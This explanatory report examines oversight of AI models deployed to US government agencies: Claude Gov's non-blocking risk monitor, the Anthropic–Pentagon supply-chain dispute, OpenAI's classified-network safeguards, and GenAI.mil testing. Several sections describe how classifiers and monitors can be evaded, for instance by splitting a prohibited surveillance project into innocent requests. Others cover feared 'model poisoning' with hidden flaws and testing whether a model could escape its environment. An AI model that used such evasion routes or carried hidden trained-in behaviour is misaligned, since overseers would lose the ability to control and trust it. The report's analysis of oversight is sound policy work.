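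If an official on a classified network asked Claude Gov to help track the movements of thousands of Americans, the model might refuse because of its training. If it did not, the monitor might record a high score, but it would not block the answer or alert Anthropic. It is unclear who at the Pentagon reads the scores, if anyone does. Anthropic would probably learn of the breach only from a whistleblower or a journalist.

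### The unclassified service

Claude for Government has a similar name but is a separate product, an application and online service for agencies' unclassified work. The government has authorized it at FedRAMP High. Anthropic's *Security and data handling* states that Anthropic cannot view conversations. Transcripts stay on the user's computer. The service passes each request to the model without logging its content and keeps only metadata, and the application never sends error or usage reports to Anthropic.

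Anthropic cannot see prompts on a classified network because it has no access to the network. Claude for Government prompts pass through an online service that Anthropic set up not to record them. Anthropic could presumably still replace the model or suspend an account on that service. It could also change what the service logs, although logging agencies' prompts would probably require their agreement and a security review.

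Agency administrators can block a tool or require the user's approval each time Claude uses it, and they can limit which folders and websites Claude can reach. By default, Claude has to ask before it searches the web or writes to a file outside the folders the user has attached. These settings help protect against the agent's mistakes, but they do little about a person who asks for something harmful.

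Supervising users takes more effort because the service has no built-in point at which an agency can inspect content. An agency can examine traffic at its own network proxy, or collect records of which tools Claude used and whether someone approved them. Anthropic's compliance log covers identities and configuration changes but not conversations. If an agency suspected an employee of misuse but had not captured the traffic, the transcripts would be on the employee's computer.

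| | Commercial Claude | Claude for Government | Claude Gov on classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's view of prompts | Handles them on its own systems | Does not log their content | None |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect and sometimes intervene | No inline content inspection, misuse classifiers unclear | Risk scores only, which Anthropic cannot see |
| Who installs a new model | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic | The Pentagon, after testing |
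| Can Anthropic switch the model off? | Yes | Presumably | No |

The first column describes Anthropic's own service. Where Amazon or Microsoft sells Claude, the answers can differ.

### The argument over two restrictions

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

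Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave practical reasons. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. He also said that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with large amounts of data, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He argued that Anthropic knew how its models could fail and was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations.

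The Pentagon thought Anthropic was trying to set limits beyond those in the law. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

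Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which he formalized on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave Pentagon organizations 180 days to remove Claude, a period that ended at the start of September.

A four-page memorandum by Michael, who had also led the negotiations, gave the reasons. He wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" and might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He described Claude as a black box under the control of a hostile party. He also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

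The strongest evidence for a veto is Michael's account of a negotiating meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders stated that the Pentagon would have to phone the company in real time for permission to depart from one of the two restrictions. Anthropic denies ever seeking a role in approving operations, and the court understood the remark as an offer to allow exceptions. Even so, a commander who followed the contract might lose valuable time waiting for the company's answer, so a contract can disrupt an operation even when the vendor has no access to the model.

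The Pentagon's other actions are hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. It planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

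### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws. Both let him exclude a supplier to prevent sabotage or similar interference with government technology, and the second also mentions extracting data. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, which reached opposite results:

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
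| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early decision | 26 March 2026: suspended the designation | 8 April 2026: refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Latest known status | Government expected to appeal | Request for a rehearing pending |

The August ruling relied heavily on Anthropic's lack of access. The California court found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology and could have corrected this by letting Anthropic respond before the designation. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its only remaining justification was distrust of Anthropic, which the court traced mainly to the company's public criticism. The court held that the government had retaliated against protected speech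 and denied Anthropic due process. It also held that the law covers covert sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor. The next day, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The September ruling did not reverse this decision. The two designations are distinct actions, as the government had pointed out earlier that month (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). The appeals court considered only the second and found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's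 responsibility (case summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It ruled this way even though Anthropic had told the court in detail that the company could not access a model once it was deployed.

Other suppliers may now have to worry about the same treatment. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and makes contractors' position less certain. A laboratory that wants to sell to the Pentagon has a new reason not to propose safety restrictions, or at least not to defend them in public.

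On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported its argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the second designation stands whatever happens to the first. When the courts first split in April, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could not take part in new Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies.

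### Vendor control as a safeguard and a threat

The government feared that Anthropic could shut the model off remotely. To show in its lawsuits that it was no threat, Anthropic had to prove that it could not enforce its own restrictions. The two bans therefore depend on the Pentagon's willingness to follow them.

There is a reasonable case for giving a vendor more control than this. An agency is badly placed to detect misuse that its own leaders have ordered, and few outsiders can observe a secret system. A vendor that can see how its model is used, and can withdraw it, is one of the few independent checks available. It may also notice technical failures that the agency would miss.

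The case against is stronger in wartime. Soldiers could lose a tool they rely on because the vendor made a mistake or its executives changed their minds. The company would also be judging operations without the classified context, and voters cannot remove its executives. Few militaries would accept a weapon that its manufacturer could turn off, and it is hard to blame the Pentagon for rejecting such an arrangement, though Anthropic was not offering one.

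Training is the only remaining way Anthropic could influence the model. By the summer, the government had shifted its argument to this risk, warning of "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might build hidden flaws into a future version. This worry is harder to dismiss than the one about an off switch, because testers can try only a small fraction of possible prompts and a hidden flaw might appear only in rare circumstances. But it applies to every laboratory that supplies the Pentagon, and the government gave the California court no evidence that its own tests were inadequate.

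Training is also the only stage at which a laboratory can impose a lasting restriction without needing later access. Anthropic could in principle train Claude Gov to refuse to select human targets autonomously. Technically, that resembles the sabotage the government fears, because in both cases the model declines to do what a military user wants. But Anthropic would tell the Pentagon about the refusal in advance and testers could confirm it, so no commander would discover it during an operation.

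Another option is for cleared reviewers outside the military chain of command, such as an inspector general's staff, to read the risk scores and investigate the worst cases. That would provide some independent supervision without giving a company access to secrets or the power to interrupt an operation.

### Lag or adaptation

Anthropic deliberately reduced refusals in Claude Gov at its customers' request and advertised the change as an improvement, so the reduction is not an example of safety controls lagging behind capabilities. The exceptions to the usage policy are also deliberate.

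The weak monitor is harder to classify. Anthropic cannot see the risk scores because the system is isolated, but isolation does not explain why the monitor cannot block prompts, since a filter can work without a connection to the vendor. Someone apparently decided that Claude Gov should record risky prompts and let them through. The Pentagon may not have wanted software that could interrupt its work, or Anthropic may have expected too many false alarms on military subjects. Neither has publicly explained the choice.

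A real lag can still arise when Anthropic makes its models harder to manipulate, because classified users must wait for Anthropic to prepare a Claude Gov version and for the government to test and install it. The Claude Gov announcement did not name the commercial models that Claude Gov was based on, so it gives no starting date for measuring this delay.

The supply-chain dispute probably lengthened the delay. An organization ordered to remove Claude within 180 days has little reason to test and install a safer version, so anyone still using Claude Gov during that period may well have had an old model.

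## OpenAI's agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks

On 27 February 2026, the day it broke with Anthropic, the Pentagon agreed to use OpenAI's models on classified networks. OpenAI said the deal kept the two restrictions that Anthropic had refused to give up, added a third, and let OpenAI enforce all three technically. If so, OpenAI can see what the military does with its models and use software to stop prohibited uses, two abilities that Anthropic told the courts it lacked.

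The public evidence is mostly OpenAI's own statements, a few contract clauses it chose to quote, and papers the government released with heavy redactions.

### From prototype to classified deployment

The agreement extended an existing contract. The Pentagon first announced OpenAI's award in June 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). In July, as Dawn reported, it announced the award again alongside awards to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The federal contract tracker HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as an "other transaction agreement", a flexible type of contract outside the main federal purchasing rules. The award now runs until June 2027.

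The Intercept, a news outlet, sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, reports that all four companies agreed to give the Pentagon their best language models, comment on its AI strategy and take part in simulated scenarios. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on its missions.

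The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their next models. A forecast might give officials early warning, but it doesn't restrain a model already in use. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products' risks. She prefers independent assessment.

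OpenAI negotiated the classified extension between a Wednesday and a Friday, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the commentator thezvi. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon regretted the haste. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him telling employees that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

### The safeguards and the access they need

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, lists three "red lines". The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Several safeguards are supposed to enforce these limits.

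The models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices such as drones or aircraft. This keeps the weights where OpenAI can attach its other controls. OpenAI also argues that the cloud-only restriction rules out fully autonomous weapons, which in its view would need a model on board. The restriction requires OpenAI to control where the weights go, but not to see any prompts. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman told staff OpenAI would decide which models to deploy and where.

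OpenAI's safety stack is the set of filters, monitors and other safeguards it runs around a model. For the Pentagon, the stack includes classifiers that OpenAI says it will run and update. OpenAI also promised not to supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training.

The safety stack needs more access than any other safeguard. The software has to run inside the classified cloud, in the path of every request. Someone has to bring in each new version, and OpenAI's staff have to see at least some of the results. OpenAI did not name the cloud's operator. If it is Microsoft, whose Secret and Top Secret clouds already had OpenAI's models, the two companies would need a different arrangement from the usual Azure one, in which OpenAI sees no prompts.

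OpenAI's engineers are also supposed to work alongside the military, with safety researchers "in the loop", and all of them need security clearances. According to The Intercept, the February contract lets the engineers work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The engineers might notice a worrying project that a classifier would miss, but their main job is to help officials use the system. OpenAI did not explain what being "in the loop" involves. It could mean reading flagged prompts, or only advising on how to improve the system.

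Finally, the contract limits what the Pentagon may do, and OpenAI can terminate it if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Neither protection depends on a technical connection, but OpenAI would have to learn of a violation before it could object.

| Safeguard | What it could prevent or detect | Access OpenAI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Copies of the model on drones and other devices | Control over where the weights go |
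| Safety stack | Prohibited prompts and answers | Software in the path of each request, a way to update it, and sight of the results |
| Cleared staff | Suspicious projects and technical failures | Clearances, and permission to see the relevant work |
| Contractual limits | Uses that Pentagon lawyers accept as prohibited | None in advance, but evidence of a breach to enforce them |
| Termination | Continued use after a breach | Evidence of a breach, and a government willing to stop using the model |

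OpenAI contrasted this arrangement with those of other laboratories, which it said had weakened their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. thezvi disputes that this describes Anthropic, saying that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. The later court record is closer to OpenAI's version, since it describes a monitor that could not block anything and whose scores Anthropic could not see. However, Anthropic was describing a system already in use, in a case where the government could challenge its account, whereas OpenAI, one day after signing its agreement, was describing what it intended to build.

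### Did the capability wait for the controls?

OpenAI said it had not sought a contract for classified work earlier because "we did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". If that is accurate, OpenAI held back a capability until its controls were ready, at some commercial cost, since Anthropic entered classified work first.

The claim is plausible for OpenAI's own service but not for its models. Microsoft had put GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud in May 2024, and GPT-5.2 had reached both of its classified clouds six weeks before the February agreement. Only OpenAI's direct deployment, with its own classifiers and staff, came later. Officials with access to Microsoft's clouds could already use OpenAI's models under whatever controls Microsoft and the agencies had set up.

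OpenAI did not describe the missing safeguards or say when it finished them, so it is also unclear what had become ready by February. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post by someone at OpenAI, said in early March that the contract allowed the company to build the safety stack. The post called this "a challenging enterprise" and said it was too soon to know whether the contract's conditions were sufficient. So the safeguards may have been ready enough to justify signing, with much of the work still to do.

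This did not necessarily leave a gap, because the models were not running yet either. thezvi wrote in early March that OpenAI's models were not ready for the classified networks. On 1 May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Senator Warren's office (2026) wrote in a July letter that the Pentagon plans to use the companies' technology on networks at IL6 and IL7; IL7 is presumably for systems above Secret. By September, The Intercept was describing tools based on the prototypes as deployed.

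Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published when the model or its classifiers first went into use. If OpenAI kept its promise not to deploy without guardrails, the model has never run without a safety stack, though a particular classifier could have been added later.

### The surveillance amendment

The first version of the contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with a list of existing laws. This restriction had an obvious weakness, because US agencies can buy a lot of information about Americans from data brokers. According to Axios, the original wording left out purchased location data, web browsing records and personal financial information.

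Existing law does little to close this gap. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* explains that the government may analyze purchased data in bulk, except for certain mobile phone location data under a 2018 Supreme Court case. AI makes this more worrying because it can automatically combine scattered records into detailed pictures of millions of people's lives, as Fortune (2026) noted.

Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300 per cent after the announcement, according to early reports cited by EFF, a digital rights group. Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the talks with Anthropic, and on 2 March OpenAI published new wording. Consistent with applicable laws, it bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring,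 including with purchased personal information. OpenAI added that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.

Axios reported that the two sides had not yet signed the new language. OpenAI's spokesperson said in September that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines, but the contract document The Intercept obtained is dated 27 February, before the language changed.

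Lawyers disagreed about how much the amendment achieves. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, thought it went beyond current law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. He also imagined how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get around it. In the surveillance statute that the contract cites, "surveillance" refers to intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that analyzing purchased records is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest ongoing activity, so a single search for everyone in Tulsa who went to a mosque and booked a trip to New York might not count as either.

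The first argument seems weak, because the clause expressly mentions purchased data, which would have little point if analyzing such data could never count as surveillance. The argument about single searches is harder to answer. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, identifies another problem in the word "intentionally". An analyst studying a foreign network might produce detailed information about Americans as a by-product, and the Pentagon could say that no one had intended to surveil them. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, suggests defining surveillance to cover foreseeable by-products, or adding procedures for handling them.

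### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The papers that The Intercept obtained raised doubts about the model itself. They included a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, that expanded the prototype deal. One task in it was "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", which the contract defined as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It did not specify a rate or which requests the models should stop refusing.

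Whether OpenAI agreed to this is disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicating that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed to The Intercept that the version with the refusal clause was the signed and executed contract.

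Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then said the document might be a draft but that he was unsure what it was or why the government had released it. He promised a full account of the error but later stopped replying.

Days afterwards, the Justice Department lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. A Pentagon spokesperson later said the phrase was not in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans went further, saying the company had never agreed to such language. According to Evans, the Pentagon proposed it in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it.

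OpenAI's explanation is believable. Contract drafts change, records offices make mistakes, and the Pentagon now supports OpenAI's account. But the government's first answer was a direct confirmation from its own lawyer, and it has not released the document that would settle the matter. The Pentagon's statement covers only active contracts, so it would be true even if an earlier signed version had included the clause. The papers show that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, and neither side denies this.

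Khlaaf told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards. A low refusal rate could also come from a narrower change, such as training the model to accept legitimate military requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help The Intercept prioritize targets for airstrikes, but a military planner may have lawful reasons to ask for that help. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less often when it handles classified material. Judging the risk would require separate refusal rates for legitimate military work and for requests that cross the red lines, because a model could accept nearly all of the former while still refusing nearly all of the latter.

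A compliant model could also run behind a strict classifier. The classifier would then block requests that the model would otherwise have refused, and safety would depend almost entirely on the classifier. This would fit poorly with OpenAI's promise of several layers of protection and its statement that it would not remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work.

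The version signed on 27 February, which covers classified networks, may contain answers to some of these questions. It has a task with the same title, but the government redacted all the text beneath it, along with a whole section headed "System Oversight". That section may describe OpenAI's access to prompts, its power to block requests, or supervision by the Pentagon itself.

The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI. The government had not released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the comparison is between OpenAI's classified contract and its rivals' earlier prototype contracts. It therefore doesn't show that Google and xAI have weaker oversight. No further release appears to have been reported since September.

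### What a classifier can observe

OpenAI says its architecture will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. A classifier running on each request can read the prompt, any attached documents and the model's answer. If an official asks for a list of people who attended a protest, with their home addresses, a good classifier could block the request or flag it for a reviewer.

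However, many of the facts that matter are not in the text. The classifier may receive a table of phone locations with nothing to show whether the phones belong to Americans, who collected the data, or which legal authority covers the search. It cannot detect what the official does with the answer. Someone could also split a prohibited project into many ordinary requests, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, matching two lists of names and summarizing the results. Or the official could ask the model once to write a program that does the matching, then run it on a system where OpenAI has no classifier.

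Windows on Theory reasonably counters that an imperfect safety stack can still prevent mass surveillance, because mass surveillance involves a lot of activity. Suppose a surveillance project sends 1,000 prohibited requests and the classifier has only a 1 per cent chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of missing all of them is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so OpenAI would almost certainly get some warning.

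The assumption of independence is the weak point, because if the requests all look like routine data processing, a classifier that misses the first will probably miss the rest. If military users sent a million legitimate requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would also face 1,000 false alarms a day. The few people cleared to read them might well raise the threshold for flagging and miss more real violations.

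To prevent its models from being used in autonomous weapons, OpenAI relies heavily on keeping them off edge devices such as drones, where its classifiers could not monitor them. But a model in a data centre could in principle choose a target and send instructions to a weapon over a communications link. thezvi reports that Anthropic saw little value in restricting models to the cloud because it expected any use in autonomous weapons to run through the cloud anyway. A classifier might recognize a request to choose a target without being able to tell whether a person will review the answer before the weapon is fired.

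OpenAI can therefore verify some things, such as whether a particular prompt asks for something plainly prohibited. If it has the access it describes, it could also check that its classifiers are running and that the approved model is in use. These checks would not establish that the Pentagon never crosses a red line, because that would require knowing where data came from and what happened after the model answered.

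### What "all lawful purposes" permits

The contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", and the clauses that OpenAI quoted are narrower than its red lines. OpenAI's public red line prohibits anyone from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract bars the system from independently directing them only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Similarly, the clause on high-stakes decisions covers only those that existing rules reserve for a human.

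OpenAI says the contract locks in today's surveillance and weapons rules even if the government later changes them. The quoted text partly supports this for one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date (January 2023). The surveillance clauses do not specify a version of the laws they list, and they refer to "applicable" directives. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that "lawful purposes" ordinarily means lawful at the time of use, not at signing. On that reading, the Pentagon could widen what the contract permits by changing its own policy. The contract may contain other clauses that prevent this, but OpenAI has not published them.

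Altman told employees that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply, according to Goldman. OpenAI's safety stack could then block a use that Pentagon lawyers considered legal. Tillipman considers this potentially the most meaningful protection in the deal, because software can stop an act when it happens, while a contract dispute may take months or years. She also asks which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked a use that "all lawful purposes" allows.

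In the January memo that required contracts to permit any lawful use, Hegseth also told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman seemed to think the government's acceptance of OpenAI's safety stack depended partly on bargaining power. He told staff in early March that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected a competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* reports that he said at the same meeting that operational decisions belonged to the government.

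The right to terminate adds little to OpenAI's leverage in a dispute of this kind, because the prohibited use will already have happened by the time OpenAI terminates. The standard process for disputes over federal contracts does not automatically cover other transaction agreements, so OpenAI would have only the remedies it negotiated. The Pentagon might also refuse to stop using the models. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was available.

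### What outsiders can confirm

Outsiders can read the clauses that OpenAI quoted and confirm that the contract exists, covers classified networks and provides for OpenAI engineers to work with the military. They cannot check whether the classifiers are running, what they block, who reads the alerts or how often OpenAI has updated the software. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) concluded in March that the public would have to take the company's word for it, and the papers released since have not changed that.

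OpenAI's later statements also leave unclear whether the Pentagon's models follow the company's commercial standards in full or a modified version. In a document that Amnesty International published in June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its "commercial model behavior standards" aim to prevent critical harms such as mass domestic surveillance, then listed the three red lines for its Pentagon work.

Some of the secrecy is justified. Publishing a classifier's exact rules would help people evade it, and the prompts may be classified. But testers with security clearances who work for neither OpenAI nor the military commands could send prohibited requests through the live system, including projects split into innocent-looking parts. They could record how many requests the classifiers stopped and how many alerts reached OpenAI's staff. Congress could then learn whether OpenAI's verification works, even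 if the detailed results stayed secret.

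## Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal

OpenAI also supplies a chatbot for the Pentagon's unclassified work through GenAI.mil, a portal that offers models from several companies to the Pentagon's more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has set a target for how quickly new commercial models should reach these people, so we can check whether he also set one for safety controls.

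### The portal and its users

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), all tools on the portal have IL5 approval, so staff can enter controlled unclassified information. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that Hegseth told everyone in the department to log in and use AI every day. Military Times (2026) reports that the Navy went further and ordered its organizations to move to the portal by 30 April 2026.

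Most known uses are office work, such as emails, performance reviews and award nominations, but a few are closer to operations. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the portal to write a complete operations order for an exercise. The Pentagon told Congress that nine writers did in six weeks what normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Officials at OpenAI and the Pentagon say they do not want to use the portal's models for combat, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

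DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June 2026 that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December. The Pentagon's figures suggest much lighter use. Its Chief Digital and AI Office counted over 1.6 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" in the portal's first six months. Even 99 million prompts would average about 62 per user, or one every three days. Staff had also deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. By the end of August, more than 1.7 million people had used the portal at least once.

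### When each model arrived

| Model | Announced for the portal | Expected | Available | Wait after announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | 9 December 2025 | Same day | 9 December 2025 | None |
| Grok for Government | December 2025 | Early 2026 | 31 August 2026 | About eight months |
| ChatGPT Mil | 9 February 2026 | Early July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 203 days |
| Claude | By December 2025 | "Soon" | Never | None, since the Pentagon dropped it |

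The Pentagon announced Gemini when it was ready, so its wait of zero days doesn't mean that it skipped testing. Claude dropped out because Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed usage restrictions, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

The other two models were late. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* promised Grok for early 2026, along with real-time information from Elon Musk's social network, X. The August launch announcement did not mention X and named the supplier as Starshield AI. Starshield is the government brand of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

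OpenAI gave no launch date for ChatGPT in February. In June, one of its managers said the company expected to launch in early July if the product had IL5 certification by then, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*. ChatGPT launched about eight weeks later. The Pentagon's launch announcements do not explain either delay, but the security process is a likely cause of ChatGPT's, since OpenAI had made its date conditional on certification.

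### What the testers examined

A former defense official who took part in such tests told Nextgov/FCW that preparing a frontier model for the portal is "arduous". Officials have to find computing capacity, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask it. DISA, which also grants the Impact Level approvals, builds the environment. The National Security Agency (NSA) then looks for ways an attacker might break into the environment or the model might escape from it.

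Checking whether a model could escape goes beyond ordinary cloud security and addresses a risk that AI laboratories take seriously. But a model that is securely contained can still invent a regulation, mark down one group of people in performance reviews, or help an employee do something prohibited. Here is what the Pentagon and its suppliers have disclosed about each kind of test:

| Question | Who tests it | What is public |
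|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders reach the data? | DISA and NSA | IL5 approval for all three products |
| Can the model leave its environment? | NSA | A former official's description |
| Are the answers accurate? | No named tester | A claim that web search makes Gemini more reliable, without figures |
| Are the answers politically slanted? | The Chief Digital and AI Office was to set benchmarks by April 2026 | No scores in the launch announcements |
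| Does the model help with harmful requests? | No named tester | OpenAI's general mention of safeguards |

The Pentagon may have run more tests than it has announced, and it has the means to do so. Under an earlier chief, Radha Plumb, the Chief Digital and AI Office published a toolkit of assessments to help project leaders design and use generative AI responsibly. None of the three launch announcements says whether anyone applied the toolkit to Gemini, Grok or ChatGPT.

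The Pentagon said that connecting Gemini to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". A defense official disagreed in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, published nine days after the launch. Earlier military chatbots drew on documents that users had chosen, whereas Gemini drew on stored web content by default. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy" and said that inexperienced users wouldn't know to look for the setting that turns it off.

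Both could be partly right. Web search may well help with general questions but do harm when a user needs the exact wording of a military manual. Testers could settle this by asking Gemini the same military questions with web search on and off, and counting the errors.

With Grok, the main concern was harmful output. When Hegseth announced in January that the model would join the portal, Musk was facing a backlash because Grok had generated nonconsensual explicit images and spread them on X, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. An IL5 review would not normally cover such output. The government version may have stricter filters than the one on X, or no image generator at all. At launch, the Department of War listed the government version's reasoning modes and customizable workspaces but did not describe any filter.

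### The 30-day target

In the AI strategy issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with vendors so that the newest models reach the Pentagon "within 30 days of public release". He also made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. He set no date for agreeing the schedule and no penalty for late models, so the 30 days are closer to a target than a strict deadline. But the criterion could still decide who wins a contract, and it favours a company that delivers quickly over one that holds a government version back for another month of tests.

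Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) called this ambitious target a sharp break from the past, when GPT-4 took well over a year to reach Microsoft's Top Secret cloud.

It is hard to tell whether the portal has met the target, because the launch announcements name products without model versions, leaving no release date to count from. If ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.6, which Microsoft began selling to commercial customers on 9 July, the lag was 53 days. An older model would mean a longer lag. Among other government clouds, Microsoft's classified clouds came close to the target, receiving GPT-5.2 in 35 days, less than a week after Hegseth signed the strategy. Azure Government missed it by a month, receiving GPT-5.6 in 62 days.

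The 203 days for ChatGPT Mil may not be a good guide to how long future updates will take, because OpenAI and the Pentagon were building a new service. Replacing one model with another inside an approved service should be faster, as it was in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud. Outsiders will not be able to check this unless the Pentagon publishes each model's version and installation date.

The strategy contains no equivalent target for safety controls. Hegseth set deadlines for several other things:

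| Task | Deadline after 9 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| List the data that each part of the Pentagon holds | 30 days |
| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" | 90 days |
| Put "any lawful use" language in AI contracts | 180 days |
| Demonstrate the first priority projects, including GenAI.mil | Six months |
| Install filters, monitor misuse or test for harmful behaviour | None |

The objectivity benchmarks come closest, but they concern "ideological 'tuning'" that might make a model's answers less truthful, not whether the model would help someone write malware.

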